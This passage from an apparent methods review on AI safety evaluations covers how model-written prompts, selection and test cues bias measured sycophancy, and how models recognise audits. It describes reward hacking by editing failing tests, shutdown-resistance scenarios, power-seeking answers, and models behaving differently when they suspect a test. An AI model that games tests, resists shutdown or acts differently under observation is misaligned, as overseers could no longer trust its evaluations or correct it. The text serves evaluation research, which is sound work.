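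Choosing prompts because they worked distorts the result more. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 prompts once each, and half make the target flatter the user 10% of the time and half 50% of the time. On average, the target flatters the user in 300 of the tests. If she keeps only those 300 prompts, her success rate is 100% because she has discarded every failure. If she runs them again with fresh replies, she should expect about 43%, because 250 of the 300 come from the half with the 50% rate. Both figures are higher than the 30% she would have got from the full set, and neither estimates the rate among real users.

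Selection can also favour a new model over an old one. If she picked the 300 prompts because the old model failed on them, a new model that flatters just as often, but on different prompts, will look better. Anthropic advises people who write Petri seeds to try their drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find out whether a seed can elicit misbehaviour. But if they keep the seeds that made the old model misbehave, part of a later model's apparent improvement may come from the selection.

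Some selection happens during the test. In the original Bloom, a conversation ends when the auditor elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns, so the target cannot correct itself after a failure. In one trial with a 25-turn limit, the auditor declared success and stopped early in 45% of the conversations. The current version can also run a scenario several times and report only the highest score. A target that flatters in one run out of ten has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of doing so at least once in five runs.

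Ahlqvist and colleagues turned rollback off for most of their audits so that each produced one conversation. For comparison, they let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches, and picked the branch with the most concerning behaviour. That branch scored higher than an ordinary audit on all three targets. This is a good way to find misbehaviour, but the result describes the worst branch the auditor found, not a typical conversation.

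Filtering conversations based on the target's replies can distort the results. Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that a judge considered unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the target as a test. This slightly raised the measured rate of self-favouring, which was less common in the removed conversations. The higher rate may be closer to the rate in real use. But targets may differ in when they voice suspicion, so the filter can remove different kinds of conversation from different targets. A researcher can avoid this by filtering the prompts before any target sees them.

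### Which model should write

The writer can be the target itself, another model from the same developer, or a model from a different developer. A close relationship is a concern because models may respond differently to text that resembles their own. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models tend to favour their own text when acting as evaluators. When GPT-5 was a judge in the first Petri comparison, it gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower misalignment scores than other judges did, but agreed with those judges more closely about the other targets.

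Both findings are about models as judges, so they don't show that a target is more likely to flatter a user whose message resembles the target's own writing. The resemblance might equally make the target suspicious. In Van Koevering and Field's study, GPT-4 wrote the prompts and was also one of the targets. The general pattern extended to models from Meta, Google and Mistral, so GPT-4's familiarity with its own text can't be the whole explanation.

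Models that write prompts also differ in ways unrelated to whether they are related to the model being tested. When Gupta and colleagues asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote almost none that leaned either way, Grok 4 wrote many more that leaned towards the Democrats than the other writers, and Kimi K2 wrote more that leaned conservative. In another trial, they instructed a Claude model to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation and had four models play the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed Claude model scored only about 1 point higher than the normal one, compared with about 6 points higher when the other models did.

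Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the four at exposing the planted traits. Every target in that trial was also a Claude model, so it's unclear whether Opus 4.1 is a better interviewer in general or only with other Claude models. The Petri results suggest that models aren't simply better at auditing their own family, because GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing the Sonnet models. Auditor rankings also depend on the instructions, since o4-mini elicited much more misbehaviour than the rest under an earlier version. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of its transcripts, which is a good reason to check for plain incompetence before looking for subtler bias.

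Ahlqvist and colleagues came closer to separating the roles. In the audits that had strayed furthest from their briefs, GPT-5.5 had served as the target, the critic of the auditor's drafts and the model that chose between those drafts. On ten seeds, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and only replacing the critic brought the audits back to their briefs. As critic, GPT-5.5 had kept the purpose of the test in view about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

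Another disadvantage of having the target model write its own test is that the test will share the model's blind spots. If the model doesn't recognise a curt message about a cancelled holiday as a sign of distress, it is unlikely to write one when asked for messages from distressed users, and the test will miss the cases the model handles worst.

When comparing models, it is usually safer to use a prompt-writing model from a developer whose models are not among the targets, and to give every target the same saved prompts. Bloom can do this for single-message tests. In longer audits, the researcher can keep only the opening the same, because the auditor's later messages depend on the target's replies.

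## Measuring differences in style and their effect on answers

The researcher can compare her proxy prompts with her reference set to learn how the two sets differ and whether the target answers differently as a result. These need separate measurements, because the most noticeable differences in wording may not be the ones that most affect the answers.

### Counting features

The simplest method is to count features of each prompt. Of the two invented break-up messages, the one in a person's style has 12 words, no capital letters and no question mark, while the one in a model's style has 35 words and no mistakes. Other useful counts are polite phrases, spelling errors per 100 words, and the number of facts the user gives before asking for anything. If the proxy prompts are three times too long, the researcher can see this at once and tell the writer to shorten them.

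A researcher should compare the spread of each count as well as its average. Natural messages might range from 3 to 400 words while every proxy prompt has about 40, and the averages could still match.

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies of the features that distinguish model-written text. The studies most often found a formal, impersonal style, a smaller vocabulary and more repetition. Models also used phrases like "felt sick" and the verb "hate" less often than people did, and were seldom rude. A model with these habits would be bad at writing test prompts in the voice of an angry customer.

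Of the 44 studies in the review, 25 used GPT-3.5, and the most common texts were scientific papers, news articles and essays. Some of the findings don't carry over to other models and other kinds of text. For example, according to the review, models typically use fewer adjectives, but a newer study of seven open models found more adjectives before nouns in almost every case. The published lists help a researcher decide which features to count, but she still has to count them in her own prompts.

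That newer study also shows how to combine many counts into one measure. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, turned each text into a list of 67 numbers, such as how often it used the past tense. They then used a similarity score that is 1 when two texts have identical lists and falls towards 0 as the lists diverge. For a set of human texts and a set of model texts,

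distance² = average similarity within the human set + average similarity within the model set − 2 × average similarity across the two sets.

If both sets came from the same source, a text would resemble the other set as closely as its own, and the squared distance between the sets would be about zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the human set, 0.70 within the model set and 0.62 between the two. The squared distance is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.62, or 0.06.

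To find out what counts as a large distance, Nieth and colleagues compared human texts with other human texts. Two random samples of 600 rarely had a squared distance above about 0.0025. Every model's texts were farther than this from the human texts in all five kinds of writing, even after the model had seen up to three human examples. The gap was especially large for spoken conversation, which is probably the closest of the five to chat messages. A researcher can make a similar baseline by splitting her reference set at random and comparing the halves. Without this baseline, she can't tell the writer's influence from ordinary variation between samples.

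The full set of 67 counts won't work for most chat prompts, because the counts become stable only in texts of about 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). A 12-word message would score zero on most of the features. The researcher could pool many short messages before counting, though this hides how much they vary, or she could use only a few features that make sense in a single line of text.

### Scoring how much a message resembles a user's

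A judge model can rate features that are hard to count with a program, such as how much a user reveals at once. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* used this method to compare real and reconstructed user messages in WildChat conversations. GPT-5 wrote the most likely last user message in each conversation from the earlier messages, without seeing the real one. GPT-5 Mini then rated the real and reconstructed messages separately, from 1 to 5, for brevity, informality and "information pacing", which is high when the user holds back details instead of giving them all at once.

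Real messages scored 4.07 overall, compared with 2.94 for GPT-5's imitations. The gap was 1.56 points for information pacing and about 0.9 points each for brevity and informality. GPT-5 could imitate the whole preceding conversation. A model writing prompts from a brief has no such conversation to imitate, so its prompts might well score lower.

The judge was less reliable on informality than on brevity or information pacing. In a separate check, 30 people rated 200 model-written requests on the same scales. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.80 for brevity and 0.75 for information pacing, but only 0.44 for informality. The judge gave nearly every request an informality mark near the minimum, while people gave average marks between 2.2 and 3.3. People also disagreed with each other more about informality than about the other two qualities.

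The scale also treats terse, casual and vague messages as user-like by definition. Some real users write long, careful messages, and in 37% of the pairs the real message did not score higher than the reconstruction. All the real messages were the last in their conversations, and such follow-ups are often very short, so the gap for opening messages could be different.

Adjusting the prompts to maximize this score would be a mistake. In another experiment, the researchers altered a small model's internal activity to make its requests more like a user's. When the alteration exceeded a certain strength, the requests shrank to little more than a repetition of the task description, but their scores kept rising.

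### Classifiers and embeddings

A classifier can find differences that nobody thought to count. The researcher labels each prompt as natural or proxy, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. All versions of a scenario should be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier may score well by recognising the scenario rather than the writer.

The usual summary is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen proxy prompt a higher "model-written" score than a randomly chosen natural prompt, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two proxy prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two natural prompts score 0.7 and 0.2. The proxy prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. For comparison, the WildChat messages outscored their reconstructions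 on user-likeness in about 76% of pairs, counting ties as half.

A classifier will use whatever separates the two sets, including the topic. If most of the proxy prompts are about break-ups and most of the natural ones are about code, the AUC will be close to 1 even if both writers have the same style. To measure style, the researcher has to match the topics first. It also helps to train the classifier on the kind of prompt she is testing. Nieth and colleagues found that a classifier trained on all five kinds of writing was less accurate than classifiers trained on each kind separately.

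A high AUC shows that the writer's messages differ from real users' messages, but it doesn't show whether the difference affects the target's answers. For example, if the writer ends every message with a full stop and real users never do, the AUC will be 1, though the target may answer both kinds of message in the same way.

A low AUC can also be misleading, because when a behaviour is rare, a few unusual prompts can account for most of the measured rate. If 3% of the proxy prompts contain a plea like "tell me I did the right thing", which no natural prompt contains, and the rest are indistinguishable from natural ones, the best possible AUC is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But if the target flatters everyone who makes the plea and 1% of everyone else, the measured rate of flattery is about 4% instead of 1%.

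The third method uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher can plot the embeddings of both sets and look for separate clusters. This helps find gaps in coverage, because a cluster of natural prompts with no proxy prompts nearby represents a kind of user the writer has missed. It works less well for style, because an embedding built to capture meaning may barely change when the spelling mistakes are removed.

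Researchers often report how well a flat boundary separates the two sets of embeddings. Testing on held-out prompts is even more important for this measure than for an ordinary classifier, because a flat boundary can separate many prompts by chance. With 1,024 numbers per prompt, a common size, it can almost always separate up to 1,025 prompts perfectly, even if the same person wrote them all.

Similar embeddings don't guarantee similar answers, either. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared pairs of prompts that asked for the same fact. When people wrote both prompts, the similarity of their embeddings correlated at 0.53 to 0.58 with how often the two produced the same answer. When a person wrote one and an algorithm wrote the other, the correlation was at most 0.18. The algorithm's prompts were optimised strings of near-nonsense, and the two models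 were small and are now old, so fluent proxy prompts may behave more like the human ones. Still, it is risky to assume that two sets of prompts are interchangeable because their embeddings overlap.

### Comparing answers to human-written and model-written questions

To find out whether the differences matter, the researcher has to compare the target's answers. The most direct published comparison, from 2024, uses Perez and colleagues' 2022 set of multiple-choice questions on 16 traits and abilities. People wrote about a third of the 24,500 questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest.

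In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, crowd workers rated the model-written questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the answer labels. However, a relevant and correctly labelled question can still get different answers from a human-written question about the same trait.

The 2024 team put the human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and recorded how often each model chose the answer that displayed the trait. The rates for the two sets differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku, which suggests that the sets did not measure the same thing equally well. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

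Each trait had several hundred questions of each kind, so chance can't explain a gap this large, but an error in the answer key might. The team also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted, so the power-seeking answer was labeled as the harmless one. They did not state whether they had corrected this before calculating the 25% and the 88%. If the key was wrong for only one of the two sets, the true gap is 13 points instead of 63. The averages over all 16 categories are safer evidence than this single gap, though the same error could have inflated them a little.

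The two sets also differed in ways that have little to do with how a model writes. Human-written questions sometimes offered as many as eight answers, while model-written ones always offered two. If only one option displayed the trait, a target that picked at random would choose it half the time with two options and an eighth of the time with eight. Every human-written question, but no model-written one, ended with "Answer:", which prompts the target to reply with a letter.

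The team computed embeddings of the questions and their answer options and found that a simple classifier could tell the two sources apart with 99% accuracy. This surprised the team, who had trouble telling a random sample of the questions apart by reading them. When they had a model describe the clusters, it listed differences in formality, readability, real-world context and topics such as politics and the economy. The layout may also have contributed, because a classifier could identify the source of nearly every question just by checking for "Answer:" at the end.

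The team then had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write new questions from the original descriptions and examples. They also extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the model to use them. For power-seeking, these topics included the US presidency, admiration for powerful people, and decisions about supervising others. With both changes, the average gap in answers fell to 2–3 points, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%.

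The better writer didn't make the gap this small until the team also matched the topics, which suggests that topic contributed to the gap as well as style. A model might turn down the presidency but accept a seat on a committee, so a set with more questions about committees would make it look more power-seeking. But the new writer also changed the wording, and the team changed other parts of the procedure, such as writing 40 questions per request. They did not measure the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the original gap came from style.

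The classifier was still right 70% of the time, yet the answers were almost the same, so most of the remaining differences between the questions had little effect on these two targets. How far 70% is above chance depends on the proportion of questions from each source. If two-thirds of them came from a model, always guessing "model" would be right 67% of the time. The AUC does not depend on this proportion.

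The team was not sure that the human-written questions were right and the original model-written ones wrong. They had GPT-4o mini grade every question from 1 to 10 on how well it tested its trait, and the human-written questions averaged 7.2, while the model-written ones averaged 8.1. The examples that Anthropic's researchers had written to guide the original writer also scored lower than the model-written questions, averaging 7.5. The grading instructions favoured realistic scenarios over direct questions about preferences, which may suit a model's way of writing, and the grader was itself a model. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the model-written questions were better, but they are a good reason not to treat the human-written ones as a gold standard. The team left the topic instructions out of its final question sets because the human-written questions had not covered every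 topic that mattered.

None of these questions are natural prompts, since real users don't ask a chatbot about its ambitions by having it choose between (A) and (B). The comparison shows that two reasonable-looking sets of questions about the same traits can give very different results, but not which set better predicts what the models would do in use.

The result is also old, since the writer was a model from 2022 and both targets are several generations out of date. There seems to be no published replication with current models. Related work on sycophancy, the research term for flattery and undue agreement, suggests that the format of a question still matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites a study by Gringras in which switching between multiple-choice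 and open-ended questions shifted measured safety by 5 to 20 points.

*FIGS* (2026) is more reassuring about sycophancy. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations and found that sycophancy rates stayed stable across three simulated users. Failure rates on a second measure, which used scenarios where the user deserved support, were less stable and rose when a stronger model played the user. The choice of writer can therefore affect results for one behaviour but not another in the same study.

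### Keeping the request fixed and changing the wording

A researcher can isolate the effect of style by rewording one request in several ways and comparing the target's answers. A small project in 2026 tried this with 14 models, ranging from weak to among the best available. The team used tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, and had GPT-4o mini reword the user's prompt in 26 ways, from typing errors and changes of format to changes of tone and framing. They expected stronger models to be less affected and changes of tone to matter more than typing errors.

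The data supported neither prediction. Most rewordings raised the misalignment score for some models and lowered it for others, and an effect in one test seldom appeared in the next. For sycophancy, though, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did. Presenting the request as hypothetical fairly consistently made models more sycophantic. This effect was smaller in stronger models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend.

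The project was too small to detect moderate effects, so these results don't show that wording is harmless. It used two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and ran each rewording four times. For a target that is honest half the time, eight runs give a rate with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a rewording could lower honesty by 20 points and go undetected. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

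It is also possible to see an effect of style where there is none. With 26 rewordings, 14 models and three tests, there are 1,092 comparisons, about 55 of which would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone. The effect of hypothetical framing is more credible than most because it appeared in many models, but this framing changes more than style. Asking "suppose someone quit their job like this, was it brave?" also changes who is asking and what is at stake. A model did all the rewording, so some of the other versions may have drifted from the original request too, as about a quarter of the rewritten turns in *PersonaFactory* did.

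A researcher needs roughly 1,100 replies to each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 20% to 25%. Somewhat fewer are enough if she compares each prompt with its own rewording, because differences between topics then cancel out. It is better to collect those replies from many different requests than from repeated runs of a few, because a thousand runs of two requests would show precisely how wording affects those two but very little about how it affects others.

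Using one neutral wording for every prompt does not solve the problem, because the test may then underestimate sycophancy in real use. Real users present the same situation with confidence, doubt or distress, and *SyPS* (2026) found that such cues change how sycophantic a model is.

### When a writer's habits add up

Most wording changes probably have small effects, but a writer makes dozens of choices in every prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler studied how small effects combine in *Model Hypnosis* (2026). They placed irrelevant text before a question with two possible answers, such as a yes-or-no question about morality, and made minor changes to that text, such as paraphrasing a sentence or replacing one typo with another.

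The effects came close to simple addition when measured in *log-odds*. If a target gives an answer with probability *p*, the log-odds of that answer are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. Approximately,

log-odds of the answer = baseline + effect of the first choice + effect of the second choice + …

This sum typically explained about three-quarters of the variation between prompts, but in some cases only about a third. Random small choices mostly offset each other, but when all the choices pushed in the same direction, they could often reverse the answer, even though no single choice looked important. The combined range was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. Some recent reasoning models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were also susceptible.

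Suppose the target flatters 20% of real distressed users, and the writer has 20 habits of wording that each shift the log-odds of flattery by 0.1 compared with natural wording. If every habit raises the log-odds, the total shift is 2, and the measured rate is 65%. If each habit is equally likely to raise or lower them, most of the effects cancel. The typical total shift is then 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45 in either direction, and the measured rate is about 28% or 14%.

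The second case is the better starting assumption. Boix-Adsera and Tessler looked for choices that pushed the model's answers in the same direction, so their largest effects show how far wording can move a model when it is chosen for that purpose. An ordinary writer has no particular reason to prefer commas and synonyms that encourage flattery. Even so, measuring 28% when the true rate is 20% is a considerable error.

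Whether more prompts would reduce this error depends on how consistent the writer is. If its choices vary at random around natural wording, some prompts will push the rate up and others down, and the average over 1,000 prompts will be close to 20%. If it has the same 20 habits in every prompt, every prompt has the same bias, and generating 10,000 of them makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

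Models seem to write rather consistently. In four of the five kinds of writing that Nieth and colleagues studied, most models varied less than people did. In the fifth, spoken conversation, the models varied more. Models from the same family also wrote similarly, even when they differed greatly in size, so replacing the model that writes the prompts with a smaller one from the same family probably changes little about their style.

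Stylistic habits are more likely to change answers in the same direction when they give the same impression of the user. Full sentences, correct spelling, polite phrases and calm descriptions all suggest a composed, educated user. If the target model is franker with people who seem composed, each of these habits lowers the rate of flattery, and together they could lower it considerably. Preferences for particular synonyms don't give a shared impression, so their effects are more likely to cancel out. This is only a plausible guess, since the experiment did not measure writers' habits when nobody is choosing words for effect.

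Averaging over several writer models does not remove the habits they share, and some habits are very common. All seven models in the study by Nieth and colleagues tended to use longer words than people did, and nearly all used more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "departure" where a person might write "left".

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also tested whether the same wording affects different target models in the same way. Text chosen to shift one model's answers often shifted other models' answers in the same direction, especially within a model family. This was clearest for irrelevant content and held for some paraphrases, but they found no clear sign of it for typing errors. Adding typing errors to make prompts more realistic could therefore raise one target's score and lower another's.

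## Signs that a prompt is a test, and attempts to remove them

A writer's habits can also change the target's answers by revealing that a prompt is a test. A target that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave worse, because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

Test cues distort a result only if the target notices them and then acts differently. Suppose that tests and real chats are otherwise alike, and that the target's behaviour depends only on whether it suspects a test. Then

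bias = (share of tests it suspects − share of real chats it suspects) × (rate when suspicious − rate when not).

Suppose a target model flatters the user in 10% of the chats it suspects are tests and 30% of the rest. If it suspects 40% of tests and 10% of real chats, the researcher measures a flattery rate of 22%, but the rate in real chats is 28%. The bias would be zero if the target suspected real chats as often as tests, or if its suspicion didn't change its answers, even if it spotted every test.

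Most research on evaluation awareness measures how often models recognise tests. Fewer studies measure whether this recognition changes their behaviour, though Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. Researchers in those experiments strengthened or removed a model's internal signal that it was in a test, and its safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

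### Cues from the task and cues from the setting

Souly and colleagues distinguish *task cues*, which are part of the situation itself, from *setting cues*, which come from how the situation is staged. For example, a model that finds proof of a crime on its first day as an office assistant has reason to suspect a test from the task alone, however well someone has staged the office. Setting cues include a user who writes too neatly in a crisis, or a tool that returns a file it had just reported missing.

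A researcher can remove setting cues without changing what she is testing, but task cues are often what she is testing, so removing them would change the test. Souly and colleagues argue that task cues do no harm if the same tasks come up equally often in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. The first bracket in the formula above would then be zero. This argument works for tests of flattery, since distressed people do write to chatbots. It is weaker for tests of whether a model sabotages safety research, because there are hardly any real cases for comparison.

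Telling the target that the conversation is real does not seem to help much. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), a system message stating that the model was in deployment failed to convince models when the style of the prompt suggested a test. They suspected a test about as often or more with no system message. Rewording the system message also has modest effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tried this on 35 open models, many of them small, and their AUC for telling tests from real use fell by at most about 0.10.

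### Measuring how real a test looks

The most direct sign of evaluation awareness is that the target mentions it. A judge model can search the target's replies, and its reasoning where available, for remarks such as "this looks like a test". But a model can recognise a test and not mention it. Souly and colleagues found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when they asked the models directly, the Opus preview was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real sessions. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not see its reasoning. Mentioning a test also doesn't prove that a model believes it is in one, because models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

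Another method is to show a model the finished transcript and ask how real it looks. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The ratings bunched around a few values, and the model confidently labelled some of Kissane's own coding sessions as tests. In Li and colleagues' data, six models judged one another's real coding sessions using two questions, and wrongly called them tests about half the time.

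Kissane and colleagues prefer the *realism win rate*, which adapts a comparison from the UK study. Researchers show a judge model a test transcript and a real one, tell it that exactly one is a test, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairings in which the judge picks the test. For example, if the judge picks one test transcript over the real conversation in 2 of 25 pairings, that transcript's win rate is 8%. If it picks a second test transcript in 9 of 25, the win rate is 36%, and the average for the two is 22%.

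A perfect imitation would score about 50%, because the judge could do no better than chance. If the judge ranks all the transcripts consistently, the win rate is one minus the AUC, so 22% corresponds to an AUC of 0.78. Forcing a choice also removes the effect of any general tendency to label transcripts as tests, because the judge must still pick one of the two.

Comparing transcripts in pairs does not remove suspicion of particular subjects. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with other real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 consistently judged harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and coding sessions the most. A flawless imitation of a harmful conversation would therefore score well below 50% against a set of routine ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Counting only suspicion that a model voiced in its answer gave far fewer false alarms on this material. Sonnet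 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion only about 1% of the time when answering the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations.

One solution is to use the win rate of comparable real conversations as the standard. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) did this for audits that pick up where a real coding session left off. The reference set included ten sessions with real misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone would not identify the audits. When both were cut to the same length, the audits had a win rate of 0.44 and the sessions they continued had a win rate of 0.45.

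Researchers often use the target model as the judge, so an audit may seem realistic only because of that model's peculiarities. At least for the coding audits that Ahlqvist and colleagues made more realistic, the gains remained when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 swapped places as judges. A more basic limit is that the judge knows a test is there. Its success shows what a model can detect when it looks for signs of a test, which a target answering a user's question may not do.

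### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench*, by Li and colleagues, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from other sources, mostly real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation arose from a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. All 12 models date from before April 2026, so current models may well be better at detecting tests.

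The results depend on how the researcher asks. Questions that an earlier study had chosen for one model understated other models' AUC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues picked questions for each judge separately. Asking about tests may also make a model more suspicious. If asking raises every score equally, the AUC stays the same, but it may raise some scores more than others. Nobody has ruled out that a model could recognise a test and lie about it.

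Of the 13 benchmarks compared in detail, Petri audits were the hardest to recognise as tests, but models still usually recognised them. Averaged over each model's own questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled them as tests 97% of the time, Opus 4.6 91% and GPT-5.4 62%. GPT-5.4's figure ranged from 38% when it was asked about the motive for the conversation to 90% when it was asked how natural the conversation seemed.

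Models also differ in which cues they treat as signs of a test. One transcript contained a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 did not, on the grounds that real work gets reviewed too. A cue like this could bias the scores of some targets but not others.

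The UK study by Souly and colleagues, which staged its tests in a detailed imitation of Claude Code with its system message and tools, shows how much recognition depends on the task. Models could barely recognise staged versions of ordinary coding tasks but could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. The imitation helped even with the sabotage audits, which Sonnet 4.5 found less test-like 74% of the time when compared with the original Petri's. It removed most of the setting cues that these models could use but left the task cues.

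Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test, usually with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives a reason to be careful with such scores. Researchers build many of these probes by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, and Noël varied only the wording of the announcements. On four models of different sizes, one wording made larger models look much more aware of tests, and another made them look less aware. A probe that carried no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the test prompts and real prompts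 were so different in form.

### More realistic opening messages

If model-written messages reveal that a prompt is a test, a natural remedy is to use a model that writes more like a person. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a companion to the coding study, built several. The team took opening messages from WildChat, had Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describe each one, and trained *base models* to turn the descriptions back into messages. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, so it has less of an assistant's style to unlearn. The team also tried Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, with no extra training, giving it many pairs of descriptions and messages in its prompt.

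All of the trained generators fooled a judge far more often than Haiku did when it wrote the messages itself, even when Haiku was given many examples. They also followed the description better. But every generator did worse on descriptions of coding requests, which are unlike most of WildChat.

The team then gave the Llama generator to a Petri auditor as a tool. The auditor described a message, received several versions and sent one to the target. Sonnet 4.5 ran ten audits of up to 30 turns on each of five sycophancy scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the target. The judge compared them with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in a vulnerable or unusual situation. The realism win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would score, but the rate for whole audits did not improve.

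The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the generator, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. It continued to cite the harmful subject matter and what the team calls a "clean narrative arc", in which each message advances a plot. The man from the break-up example might first mention that he can't sleep, then reveal that he texted her mother, then ask whether to drive to her house that night, with each message testing the target's advice harder. A real user might ask about the text, ignore the answer, ask for a film to watch and leave. An auditor is trying to elicit a particular behaviour, so its messages tend to build towards it, even if each one sounds natural.

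When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat arc. So a neat arc seems to distinguish audits from natural conversations, while harmful content also makes the judge suspect real ones. Length may explain part of the result. Most WildChat conversations are short, and in a related experiment Kissane and colleagues noticed a judge citing the audit's greater length.

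A base-model generator seems well worth using for a test that consists of single messages, like the researcher's 1,000. Showing the auditor real messages for inspiration is not an adequate substitute, since Kissane and colleagues saw no substantial gain when they tried it on single-turn sycophancy audits. The generator study measured only realism, so it is unknown whether the more natural openings changed how sycophantic the target was.

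### Real code and a rewritten shutdown scenario

In coding audits, much of what the target reads comes from files, tool descriptions and error messages rather than from the user. A standard Petri auditor has to invent all of this material. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system messages, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, and tested whether this made audits for *reward hacking* more realistic. A model hacks the reward when it meets the measure of success without doing the task, for example by editing a failing test so that it passes.

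Each of the five seeds set up a codebase with a real bug and a test that no honest fix could pass. The user asked the target to fix the code and leave the tests alone. Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target, with ten audits per seed. The average realism win rate against real Claude Code sessions was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% with the library. The library also beat Petri combined with a filter for implausible moves. Codebases less closely related to the seeds worked nearly as well.

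The judge now cited "too clean" environments much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a large real codebase was harder for the auditor to track than a small invented one.

The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, it rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. These results rule out only large effects, because with 50 audits per condition and a true hacking rate of, say, 20% in both, chance alone would often produce a difference of 10 percentage points. The judge could also still identify the test in about two-thirds of pairings, so Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised many audits in both conditions. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are being tested.

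Real materials can also influence the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what an auditor elicits can depend on whether it receives no extra context, real transcripts or a real codebase. In its audits of harmful compliance, GPT-5.6 refused to act as auditor without the codebase, so the three conditions could not be compared for that model. If the tested model's behaviour changes after the auditor gets better materials, the researcher has to check whether the auditor also asked for different things.

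The library hardly helped with a more dramatic scenario. In a Petri seed about resisting shutdown, the target has administrator access and learns that a script it can edit is about to replace it with a newer model. Even with the library's real materials, the win rate was near 0% against a mixture of coding sessions and WildChat conversations, some of them harmful. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the seed so that the shutdown came up during a detailed machine-learning project. This alone raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library brought it to 19.3%. Most of the signs of a test were in the task itself, and only changing the story helped much. Because the two versions tell different stories, a difference in shutdown resistance between them would not be evidence about test cues alone.

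### What Petri 2.0 changed

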